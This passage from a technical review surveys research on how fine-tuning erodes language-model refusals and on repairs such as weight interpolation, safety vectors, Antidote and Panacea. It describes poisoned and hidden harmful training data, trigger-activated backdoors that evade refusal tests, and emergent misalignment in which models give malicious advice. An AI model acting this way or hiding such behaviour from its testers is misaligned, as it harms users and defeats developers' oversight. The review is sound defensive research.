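An average can also hide large disagreements between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. SafeTune uses a trained classifier to score HarmBench responses, but counts AdvBench responses as refusals only if they begin with a stock phrase. If medical training changed how the model words its refusals, the phrase check would miss them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a refusal classifier and Llama Guard could support different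 conclusions about the same fine-tuned models.

### Why harmless data weaken refusals

Researchers don't yet agree on why fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations from earlier work. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, or depend on a small share of the weights. Models may also be "elastic", returning quickly towards their pre-trained behaviour because pre-training used so much more data. Other researchers point to how closely the fine-tuning data resemble the alignment data. The paper itself proposes that many small changes add up to a drift in dangerous directions.

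Guo and colleagues tested a popular explanation for the loss of safety, that a few unusual examples cause it because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients looked least like harmful ones. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Careful selection reduced the damage but fell far short of preventing it, so developers cannot rely on filtering the data instead of repairing the model.

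Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but disrupts the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the aligned model's internal state at the first response token into the fine-tuned model. Copying it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They treat this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its next-token scores only from that state. Copying it therefore necessarily transfers almost the whole output, wherever the damage lies.

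Repair experiments give better evidence that much of the old refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. Fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusals even after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, and relearning to refuse from scratch would presumably take more. Chhabra and colleagues also had success using the aligned model's refusal direction, which suggests the same thing.

How a model learned to refuse seems to affect how well its refusals last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that formulaic refusals are easy to learn but brittle, because they map very different harmful prompts to one narrow kind of response. The experiments by Guo and colleagues fit this at least partly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and both versions then refused every harmful request on the test. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples,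 the attack success rate was 85.7% for the version trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the version trained on about 10,000. The unmodified model, which was slightly less safe before fine-tuning, reached 75.4%. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the refusals are durable.

Fine-tuning also did deeper damage to the version with less safety training. Guo and colleagues forced each fine-tuned model to begin its response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with more safety training, so nearly all the harm there came from how responses began. In the other version, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, because many responses still complied after the apology.

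In the linear margin model, blending reverses shallow safety losses more easily than deep ones. A model that complies with 60% of harmful requests could therefore be easier to repair than one that complies with 30%, if fine-tuning only narrowly overrode the first model's refusals. Usually, though, the model that complies more has probably also had the larger shift in margins.

### Mild and severe damage

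Seth and colleagues compared three repairs on four of their fine-tuned models. The first adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. They made the vector by training the starting model further on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then subtracting the starting weights from the result. The second, SafeGrad, repeats the fine-tuning from the beginning and corrects steps that conflict with safety. The third, an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation, trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely. The table gives average refusal rates from 0 to 1.

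| Model and data | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 0.803 | 0.519 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.803 | 0.511 | 0.711 | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.781 | 0.136 | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.991 |

The safety vector gave the highest refusal rate where the damage was mild and the lowest in the other three rows. It takes seconds to apply, while the other two methods can take hours. In the last row, it still raised the refusal rate by 54 points, recovering 84% of what fine-tuning had removed, compared with about 74% in the law model and 68% in the larger coding model. The final refusal rate falls as the damage grows, but the share recovered does not.

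None of these repairs interpolates between the starting and fine-tuned models. This is clear in the mathematics row, where the safety vector raised refusals well above the starting model's rate by adding new safety training. A blend can only restore the safety the starting model had. SafeTune's catalogue includes both WiSE-FT and the method of Farn and colleagues, but the paper gives no scores for either, so they cannot yet be compared with these repairs on the same models.

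Interpolation may respond to severity differently. To first order, a safety vector of fixed strength raises a request's margin by the same amount however much fine-tuning lowered it, while interpolation raises the margin by (1 − α)(m₀ − m₁), a fixed share of the damage. Suppose a request has a margin of 4 in the starting model, 3 after mild fine-tuning and −3 after severe fine-tuning. A safety vector worth 2 points gives margins of 5 and −1, so the first ends up above its original level and the second is still too low for the model to refuse. A blend with α = 0.5 gives 3.5 and 0.5, and the model refuses in both cases. A stronger vector would also restore the lost refusal, and the blend gives up half of the task update in this example. Still, the toy result resembles the pattern in the table, where the safety vector overshot on mild damage and fell short on severe damage.

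The high scores for the other methods should be read with some caution. A model that refuses everything would score 1 on this measure, and the comparison does not include false refusals. The paper has complete task results for only two of the four models, the larger Llama fine-tuned on mathematics and on law. Constrained training scored 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and 10.1 points higher on law, so its high refusal score did not come with weaker task performance. The paper lacks this check for the coding models, where unlearning scored 0.986 and 0.991. Each figure also comes from a single run.

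Constrained training is not reliably better either. Seven other methods of this type, including AsFT and a method called Lisa, barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning, with average refusal rates of at most 0.22, and did not carry over between model families. Yet Alssum and colleagues found that Lisa reduced the attack success rate to 0% after harmless mathematics training, although the mathematics score was 19.6 instead of 24.8. The same method can apparently work very well or hardly at all depending on the model and settings, and plain interpolation has not yet been tested under such a wide range of conditions.

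### A medical assistant and a loan adviser

Seth and colleagues tested repairs to the weights in two applied cases outside standard benchmarks. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The table gives refusal rates on two lists of harmful requests and accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA |
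|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector at strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA at strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

The best repairs recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench, and RESTA made the model less safe on AdvBench. Results depended heavily on the strength of the vector. In a separate run at full strength, it cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, leaving the model far worse than before the repair. Interpolation protects against this kind of overshoot because lowering α to 0 restores the starting model.

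This case makes it hard to judge how much any repair gives up. Fine-tuning had not improved the exam score, so the developer would have done better on all three measures by keeping the starting model. The training was presumably meant to improve bedside manner, which the table doesn't measure, so a blend could have removed most of that improvement without the table showing it.

The second case is a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop a developer might well accept. But the researchers also tested it on adversarial requests they wrote about fair lending. On these, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that used a protected trait such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

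Repairing the weights raised ordinary refusals to 93.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, and the decision-quality score rose from 0.524 to 0.616. On the fair-lending requests, refusals recovered only to 4.2%, and 91.7% of responses still cited a protected trait. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had as few as 24 requests, in which case the repair added only one refusal. Interpolation could hardly have solved this problem, because the starting model refused only 8.3% of these requests and cited protected traits in two thirds of its responses.

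## Fine-tuning data that contain harmful examples

Researchers call fine-tuning data poisoned when they mix ordinary task examples with harmful requests and answers that comply with them. A customer may upload poisoned data without intending harm, since a large dataset can contain unsafe material that its owner never noticed.

The damage to safety grows with the share of harmful examples. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) compares Llama-2-7B with and without safety training after fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. The safety-trained model was slightly more resistant, but its resistance broke down once the harmful share was high enough.

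### Who controls the weights

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains the model on its own computers and lets the customer use it only through an interface. It can therefore blend the weights before anyone uses the model, and the customer cannot undo the blend. Seth and colleagues point out that constrained training requires control of the fine-tuning run and that unlearning requires written examples of the harm. A service can usually meet both conditions, so it can use these methods as well as blending.

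A company can use interpolation without knowing which customers are malicious, because it could blend every customer's model with the original. This partly answers an objection in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, where Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) argue that repair after fine-tuning is difficult because the provider rarely knows which models or examples were compromised. But if the company blended every model, honest customers would also lose some of the task performance they gained from fine-tuning.

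Blending offers no protection against someone who holds the weights, because they can skip it. A service that lets customers download the blended model also loses most of the protection, because anyone who also has the original weights can reverse the blending.

Even defences designed for released weights mostly fail against determined retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that prepare a model before release to resist harmful fine-tuning. Across four models and three learning rates, all 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one in harmfulness score. However, one defence kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low throughout, and in several runs the model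 became harmful only as it lost general ability. Blending after fine-tuning is not designed to constrain later training, so it can help only where a company keeps control of the weights.

### One coefficient for two changes

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a fine-tuning update as a wanted shift towards the task plus an unwanted shift away from safety. With poisoned data, the unwanted part includes what the harmful examples taught:

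Δ = Δ_task + Δ_harm

The blend is then

θ(α) = θ₀ + αΔ_task + αΔ_harm

The coefficient shrinks both parts by the same factor, so no choice of α changes their proportions. Blending can still separate the two behaviours if they appear at different values of α. Let a_task be the smallest share of the update at which the model does the task well enough, and a_harm the share at which it begins to answer harmful requests. A useful blend needs

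a_task ≤ α < a_harm

Such an α exists only if the harmful behaviour needs a larger share of the update than the task does.

Suppose a customer wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative, and applying 30% of the update (α = 0.3) is enough for that. The starting model refuses a harmful request with a margin of 4, and the harmful examples lower that margin by 5 when the full update is applied. In the linear margin model, the refusal lasts until α = 0.8, so a blended model with any α from 0.3 up to 0.8 can sort the reviews and still refuse the request.

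Suppose the customer is teaching the model difficult mathematics, which takes 70% of the update (α = 0.7), and the harmful examples lower the margin by 20. The model then stops refusing at α = 0.2, before it can do the mathematics, so no blend both does the task and refuses.

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that real tasks can resemble either case. Its experiments fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. They varied the amount of training, not α, so the comparison is indirect. On film reviews, 100 training examples gave 92.2% accuracy and an attack success rate of 65.5%, while 5,000 examples gave 95.2% and 79.4%. Judging by a run that barely changed the model, it probably answered a little over half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. If so, the shorter run raised the attack success rate about half as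 much as the longer one and reached nearly the same accuracy.

Grade-school mathematics looked less promising. Here they changed the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3% | 14.0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1% | 23.1% |

Measured from the first row, the run at 10⁻⁶ had 52% of the most fully trained model's accuracy gain but 64% of its added harm. Sending 52% of requests to the most fully trained model and the rest to the starting model would give the same accuracy with less harm. Blends might do better, since blending was at least as good as a lower learning rate in the CLIP experiments. But these figures give no evidence that the harmful behaviour appears late in fine-tuning.

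### Why a fixed α gives no bound

A service that uses α = 0.3 for every customer keeps 30% of each update, so the harm still depends on the update's size, which the data and training settings determine. In the film-review example, α = 0.3 leaves a margin of 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. If another customer's data lower the margin by 50, the same α leaves 4 − 0.3 × 50 = −11.

A bound also needs a limit on the update's length. Suppose the update is no longer than R, and the refusal margin never falls by more than G per unit of distance in that region. The blend's margin is then at least

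m₀ − αGR

so the model keeps the refusal whenever α is below m₀/(GR). A company could enforce such a limit by measuring each update and shrinking the long ones more. The difficulty is that G has to cover the most damaging direction. In the earlier tests on Qwen2.5-7B, even the smallest step in that direction destroyed the model's safety, so a guaranteed α would probably be too small to preserve any useful task skill.

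Defences that keep the model close to its starting point during training face a similar problem. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal representations. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it kept the model relatively safe only when the model learned very little. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate was 59.0%, but accuracy was only 5.4%. At 10⁻³, accuracy rose to 14.1% and attack success to 78.5%.

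### Pruning the harmful weights

Antidote tries to avoid the single coefficient by removing only the weights that matter most for harmful answers. After fine-tuning, it runs harmful examples through the model and scores each weight as

|w_j| × ‖X_j‖

where w_j is the weight and X_j is the input that the weight multiplies. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. Interpolation would move them back towards their starting values instead.

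On film reviews with 5% harmful examples, Antidote lowered the attack success rate from 76.7% to 61.2%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. With 50% harmful examples, attack success fell from 80.2% to 64.5% and accuracy from 93.7% to 91.7%. The remaining rates are high partly because the model was not very safe to begin with. Even fine-tuning on clean reviews alone gave an attack success rate of 52.3%. Antidote removed a little over half of the increase above that level in both cases.

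Stronger pruning eventually lowers accuracy much more than it lowers attack success. Zeroing 15% of the weights gave 58.9% attack success and 91.1% accuracy, while zeroing 25% gave 57.0% and 80.1%.

The score also may not identify harmful weights well. When Huang and colleagues used harmless data to choose the weights, the average attack success rate rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting important weights in general. That would fit the earlier projection tests on mixed mathematics and harmful data, in which usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

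### Adding a corrective change

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, first tried an even cruder repair, adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights. Adding more noise reduced harmful answers but also lowered task accuracy, which fell to 0.7% at the highest setting. Some of the apparent safety probably came from the model producing broken text, since a model that can no longer do simple mathematics is unlikely to give usable harmful instructions.

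Panacea replaces the random noise with a change chosen to make harmful answers less likely. Let L_harm be the model's loss on a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. The change is

ε = ρ∇L_harm / ‖∇L_harm‖

The step ε has length ρ and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The method updates ε throughout fine-tuning, trains the model so that the step will be effective, and adds ε to the weights at the end. Most of the safety benefit comes from this final addition. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 44.3% without it and 20.1% with it.

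The table shows Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then task accuracy, in per cent.

| Share of harmful examples | No repair | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 / 16.4 | 2.3 / 17.9 | 1.8 / 15.0 |
| 5% | 27.5 / 16.0 | 14.0 / 16.2 | 9.9 / 16.3 |
| 10% | 45.8 / 16.2 | 27.2 / 15.3 | 20.1 / 16.7 |
| 15% | 56.2 / 15.4 | 32.7 / 16.3 | 29.1 / 17.0 |
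| 20% | 67.0 / 15.2 | 35.3 / 16.2 | 34.8 / 16.2 |

Both repairs removed roughly half or more of the harmful answers at every share of harmful data, with little change in accuracy. With 1,000 test questions, differences of one or two percentage points could be chance. At 20% harmful data, the repaired models still answered about a third of the harmful requests. The unrepaired model's accuracy barely changed as the harmful share rose, so a company that checked only task performance would not notice the poisoning.

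A stronger repair involves the same trade-off. When Panacea was set to push the model harder away from harmful answers, attack success fell from 20.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 8.7%.

Panacea also depends on having harmful examples similar to those in the fine-tuning data. When the two sets came from different sources, Panacea lowered attack success from 74.6% to 11.7% when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but only from 84.8% to 41.7% when 10% was. Interpolation may have an advantage here because it needs no harmful examples.

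Wang and colleagues also compared repairs on models that companies had already aligned. The cells again give attack success, then accuracy.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-It | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.2 / 20.0 | 54.4 / 77.0 | 28.9 / 67.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8 / 20.5 | 56.8 / 76.3 | 29.9 / 67.5 |
| Antidote | 37.3 / 20.4 | 31.0 / 76.9 | 23.3 / 59.3 |
| Panacea | 35.7 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 80.3 | 19.8 / 66.1 |

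Safe LoRA had almost no effect in this test, although it had worked well in its developers' own test on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. The threshold that decides how many layers Safe LoRA corrects may explain the difference. If few layers fell below it here, the method would have left the model nearly unchanged. A repair's best published result may therefore not carry over to another dataset.

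### Choosing parts of the update

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to blending because it works on the fine-tuning update Δ itself. It estimates how much safety the model has lost, then selects the entries of Δ that preserve the most task performance while keeping the total estimated safety loss within a limit. This selection amounts to giving each entry its own α of 0 or 1. A compensation vector then counters some of the remaining loss.

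That budget addresses the weakness of a fixed α, because an upload that does more damage forces the method to discard more of the update. But it limits only the estimated safety loss, so it is only as reliable as the estimate. Lu and colleagues report that the method preserved safety across four varied datasets without reducing the task gain from harmless data. *TRACE* (2026), however, finds that Safe Delta, Safe LoRA and RESTA all trade safety against usefulness when applied across different users' models.

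Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in IRR. They remove the entries of the fine-tuning update that they identify as unsafe, then recalibrate the rest. Neither method can fully separate the task from the harmful behaviour if the same entry contributes to both.

### The missing test of interpolation

Researchers have hardly tested plain interpolation on poisoned data. Farn and colleagues used only harmless data, and the *Antidote* and *Panacea* experiments do not compare against WiSE-FT or a linear merge. Recent overviews have the same gap. *TRACE* calls parameter merging a dominant approach to repair after fine-tuning, but its examples add a safety vector or filter the update. *SLDR* (2026) reviews methods that restore selected neurons, roll back selected weights, or retrain on as little as one safety example. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists Antidote, Safe Delta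 and SafeMERGE as repairs after training. All of these methods are more selective than interpolation with a single α.

The closest direct test of averaging concerns backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, using five kinds of trigger and 20% poisoned data. Without a defence, the triggers worked 81.5% to 100% of the time. Averaging one poisoned model equally with one clean model reduced this to between 34.7% and 66.1%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 93%.

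Averaging all five poisoned models without a clean one worked even better, with attack success rates between 4.0% and 48.6%. Adding the clean model changed little. The measure also counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, so even the clean model alone scored between 3.8% and 41.4%. On another dataset, for detecting offensive language, the average attack success rate after merging was still 50.5%, compared with 42.4% for a clean model.

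These results match the earlier arithmetic for model soups, since all the models shared the task skill but each backdoor was in only one of them. Interpolating with the starting model lacks this advantage because the starting model has not learned the customer's task. A service could use a soup only if it had other models fine-tuned for the same task, preferably on data without the same poison.

Merging a backdoored model with a clean one does not always remove the backdoor. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a standard merge apparently inherited the backdoor much as it would any other ability.

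The aligned model's refusals may remain recoverable after harmful training. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, fine-tuned models on between 10 and 10,000 harmful examples, then added safety directions taken from the original model's activations. This reduced the rate of harmful responses from 60% to below 1%. The correction can be written into the model's bias terms, so it need not slow the model down. The result shows that the original model still holds information useful for the repair, but most of these models had no new task skill to preserve, and preserving such skills is the hard part for a service.

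### Harmful content hidden in useful samples

A fine-tuning service can filter the data before training begins, which would reduce the need to repair the model afterward. But filters miss some harmful examples, and privacy rules or contracts may prevent a company from inspecting everything a customer uploads. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful content hidden inside otherwise useful training samples. Two filtering models blocked far fewer of these samples than of openly harmful ones.

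A small share was enough to matter. The table gives attack success and then mathematics accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Affected samples | No defence | Lisa | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.8 / 73.8 | 28.7 / 72.4 | 27.2 / 71.8 | 16.3 / 72.6 |
| 5% | 51.5 / 74.7 | 39.3 / 72.1 | 36.4 / 72.5 | 29.6 / 72.9 |
| 100% | 81.2 / 76.1 | 57.7 / 73.9 | 51.8 / 74.8 | 33.3 / 74.4 |

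The hidden content may not account for all of the 31.8%. Harmless summarisation data alone took the same model to 20.5% in another test, and there is no matching figure for clean mathematics data. But the rise from 1% to 5% shows that even a small harmful share has a large effect. This fits Peng and colleagues' earlier finding that ten openly harmful examples could undo a model's safety training.

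All three defences act during training. Constrained SFT keeps the model close to the aligned one, most strongly in the opening tokens of a response. It cut Qwen's attack success rate from 95.1% to 21.5% when the harmful examples were openly harmful, but only from 81.2% to 51.8% when every sample had hidden content. An and colleagues' method, DR-SFT, compares an aligned model with a deliberately misaligned one at every token. When the misaligned model assigns a token a much higher probability, DR-SFT suppresses learning from that token. DR-SFT was the best defence in the table, but the attack success rate was still 16.3% at the lowest share.

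An and colleagues did not test blending. Interpolation does not use the fine-tuning data, so hiding the harmful content should not by itself make interpolation less effective. Its effectiveness depends on how much of the weight update the harmful behaviour needs, and behaviour learned from hidden content could need little enough to survive.

### Mixing in safety examples

A service can also add safety examples to the customer's data, which is easiest for a company that still has the data from the model's original safety training.

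Mixing safety data into the customer's data worked very well in tests by Peng and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues found it less effective on poisoned task data. There, its accuracy was 0.1 points higher than that of their own method, AsFT, but its attack success rate was nearly four times as high. *Lisa* (2024) alternates between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. Its average attack success rate was 3.68 points lower than with mixing, and its accuracy was 0.59 points lower.

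A company can combine defences applied before or during fine-tuning with a later repair such as Antidote, but the gains may be small. Antidote alone left an average attack success rate of 63.4% on film reviews. Adding Lisa during fine-tuning reduced this to 61.2%, and adding Vaccine, which strengthens the model beforehand, reduced it to 61.0%. Adding both gave 62.7%, so more defences did not reliably help.

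Hidden triggers are also a problem for any repair that a company adjusts by testing refusals. In one of An and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.8% of harmful requests without the trigger and 85.5% with it. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were below 0.1% and 91.2%. A company that chose α from a refusal test without the trigger would see almost nothing to repair and might keep the whole update.

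## Narrow harmful data whose effects spread

The poisoned data described so far pair harmful requests with answers that comply, so a developer can look for the damage by testing the model with other harmful requests. Training on bad answers to innocent questions can do damage that is harder to anticipate. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on such answers in one field starts giving malicious or illegal advice in fields its training data didn't cover.

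### Bad medical advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time. Correct answers did no harm, but both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, the subtle ones slightly more so. Bad advice in other fields had the same effect. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

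Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters behave badly on every subject. As evidence, they found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona", and adding it to the original model's activations made the model misaligned.

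The training answers may not have to be harmful for the effects to spread. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models on false but harmless statements. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

### The standard measure

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 using insecure code, also devised the usual test for it. Nadaf (2026) describes the test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Researchers ask a model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50, a threshold that excludes broken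 text.

The share of misaligned answers measures *broad* misalignment. Researchers measure *narrow* harm by applying the same scoring to questions in the same field as the training data. Neither number is an attack success rate, because the questions don't ask for harmful help, so a model could do well on AdvBench and badly on these measures.

The measured rate of broad misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that models with similar rates of broad misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

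### Broad misalignment fades first

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured what happens to both kinds of harm when a misaligned model goes into a merge. They used four public LoRA adapters. Two came from training on bad medical advice and two from training on risky financial advice, with one of each for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mixed each adapter's update with that of a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task:

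W = W₀ + αΔ_bad + (1 − α)Δ_other

Here α is the misaligned adapter's share of the mix. Zhou and Rodolà give the harmless adapter's share instead, so their "40% dilution" is α = 0.6. In each part of the network, they rescaled the harmless update to the length of the misaligned one so that α would be comparable across different harmless adapters. They report *retention*, the rate of misaligned answers after mixing divided by the rate before.

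Merging the medical Qwen model at α = 0.6 left 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm. Random routing at the same α would have left 60% of each. Merging therefore removed much more of both behaviours, especially the broad misalignment.

Across the four models and seven mixing shares, retention was significantly higher for the narrow harm than for the broad misalignment in 22 of the 28 combinations, and significantly lower in none. Most of the six unclear cases were at the ends of the range, where mixing had little effect or removed nearly everything. On the Llama models, the result was again 22 out of 28 with two other harmless partners, trained on mathematics and retrieval. These combinations are not independent tests, because many share a model and a baseline, but the absence of any reversal is hard to attribute to chance.

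Nor does the result seem to come from the judge. Changing the cut-off scores produced no reversals, and a second judge model from another developer agreed well with the first, as did one human annotator. The size of the gap does vary, though. With a random adapter as the partner and α = 0.75, the financial Qwen model kept 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow harm. (The caption in the paper gives an equal mix, but the rows say a quarter, which fits the other results better.)

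Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap to redundancy, meaning that the update encodes the trained behaviour in more places. When they deleted random entries from an update, the narrow harm survived better in all 30 comparisons. Another possible explanation, based on the linear margin model and compatible with theirs, is that training pushes answers to medical questions further past the tipping point than answers to general ones.

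### When both models are misaligned

Mixing the medical adapter with the financial one gave a different result. The two adapters had learned different narrow harms but shared the broad misalignment. The table shows the broad misalignment that remained, in per cent.

| Share of the first adapter (α) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
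| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |

The rows with a misaligned partner use a different baseline, the weighted average of the two models' own misalignment rates. A figure of 95% means that the merged model was almost as misaligned as a system that randomly chooses one of the two models to answer each prompt.

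This result matches the earlier arithmetic, in which averaging leaves a shared component intact. A soup of models fine-tuned on the same flawed data is therefore likely to keep the broad misalignment. Interpolating with the aligned starting model avoids this problem because that model isn't broadly misaligned.

### An ability that merging could not create

The third finding concerns a useful ability. An activation oracle is an adapter that reads another model's internal activations and answers questions about them. Zhou and Rodolà tested three oracles: one trained to classify activations, one trained to answer questions about system prompts, and a joint oracle trained on both tasks. Each had to extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on.

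The joint oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merging the two single-task oracles gave success rates between 6.2% and 12.6% across the merging rules and proportions tested. The best merge achieved 84% of the joint oracle's classification performance but only 53% of its success rate at finding the word.

To find out why, they looked for the multiples a and b that bring a combination of the two single-task updates as close as possible to the joint one, by minimising

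‖Δ_joint − aΔ₁ − bΔ₂‖²

The best combination accounted for only 37% of the joint update's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Using separate multiples for each part of the network added only three percentage points. The missing component had no effect on its own, but accuracy rose steadily to the joint oracle's level as it was added back to the best combination. Training on both tasks together had moved the weights in a direction that no weighted average of the two parents could reach.

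Merging harmless models can create a harmful ability, since two safe models merged into an unsafe one in the earlier experiments. The evidence to the contrary is thin because it covers only one ability in one family of adapters.

### A clean test with the harm still there

Because broad misalignment fades faster than the narrow harmful behavior, tests with general questions can miss the harm that remains. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 50% of medical ones. If merging at α = 0.6 reduces these rates in the same proportions as it did for the medical Qwen model, they fall to 2% and 18.5%. A developer who samples 50 answers to general questions then has a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned answer, although nearly one medical answer in five is still harmful. Zhou and Rodolà warn that merging can make a model look safer than it is, because the misaligned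 general answers that would alert a developer disappear before the harmful medical ones.

Further training can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, its broad misalignment was only 0.5%. But at the end of retraining, it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. Such recoveries may also be slower than they appear, since Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training responses.

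A broad test can also miss the early stages of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad data into correct data, the model still scored 0% on the broad test, but its toxic-persona direction was already noticeably more active. With health advice, misalignment showed up in answers when 25% of the data were bad. Examining a blended model's activations might therefore reveal a problem that sampling its answers would miss, although nobody seems to have tried this.

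### Shrinking the update without a partner

Interpolating with the starting model would remove Δ_other from Zhou and Rodolà's formula, leaving W₀ + αΔ_bad. They ran this "no-diluter" control and report an effect in the same direction as their other results, but they give no figures. A full WiSE-FT test on a misaligned model, with both harms measured along the whole curve, does not seem to have been published.

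Some of their other experiments come close to plain scaling. Random changes of moderate size usually do little to a model, so mixing in a random adapter should resemble plain scaling. Deleting a random quarter of an update's entries should too, because it leaves 75% of the update in place on average. The table compares these two methods with mixing in an ordinary harmless partner, all at α = 0.75 or its equivalent. Each cell gives the broad misalignment that remained, then the narrow harm.

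| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing with a harmless adapter | 36% / 57% | 25% / 53% |
| Mixing with a random adapter | 38% / 67% | 36% / 56% |
| Deleting a random quarter of the update | 48% / 67% | 36% / 59% |

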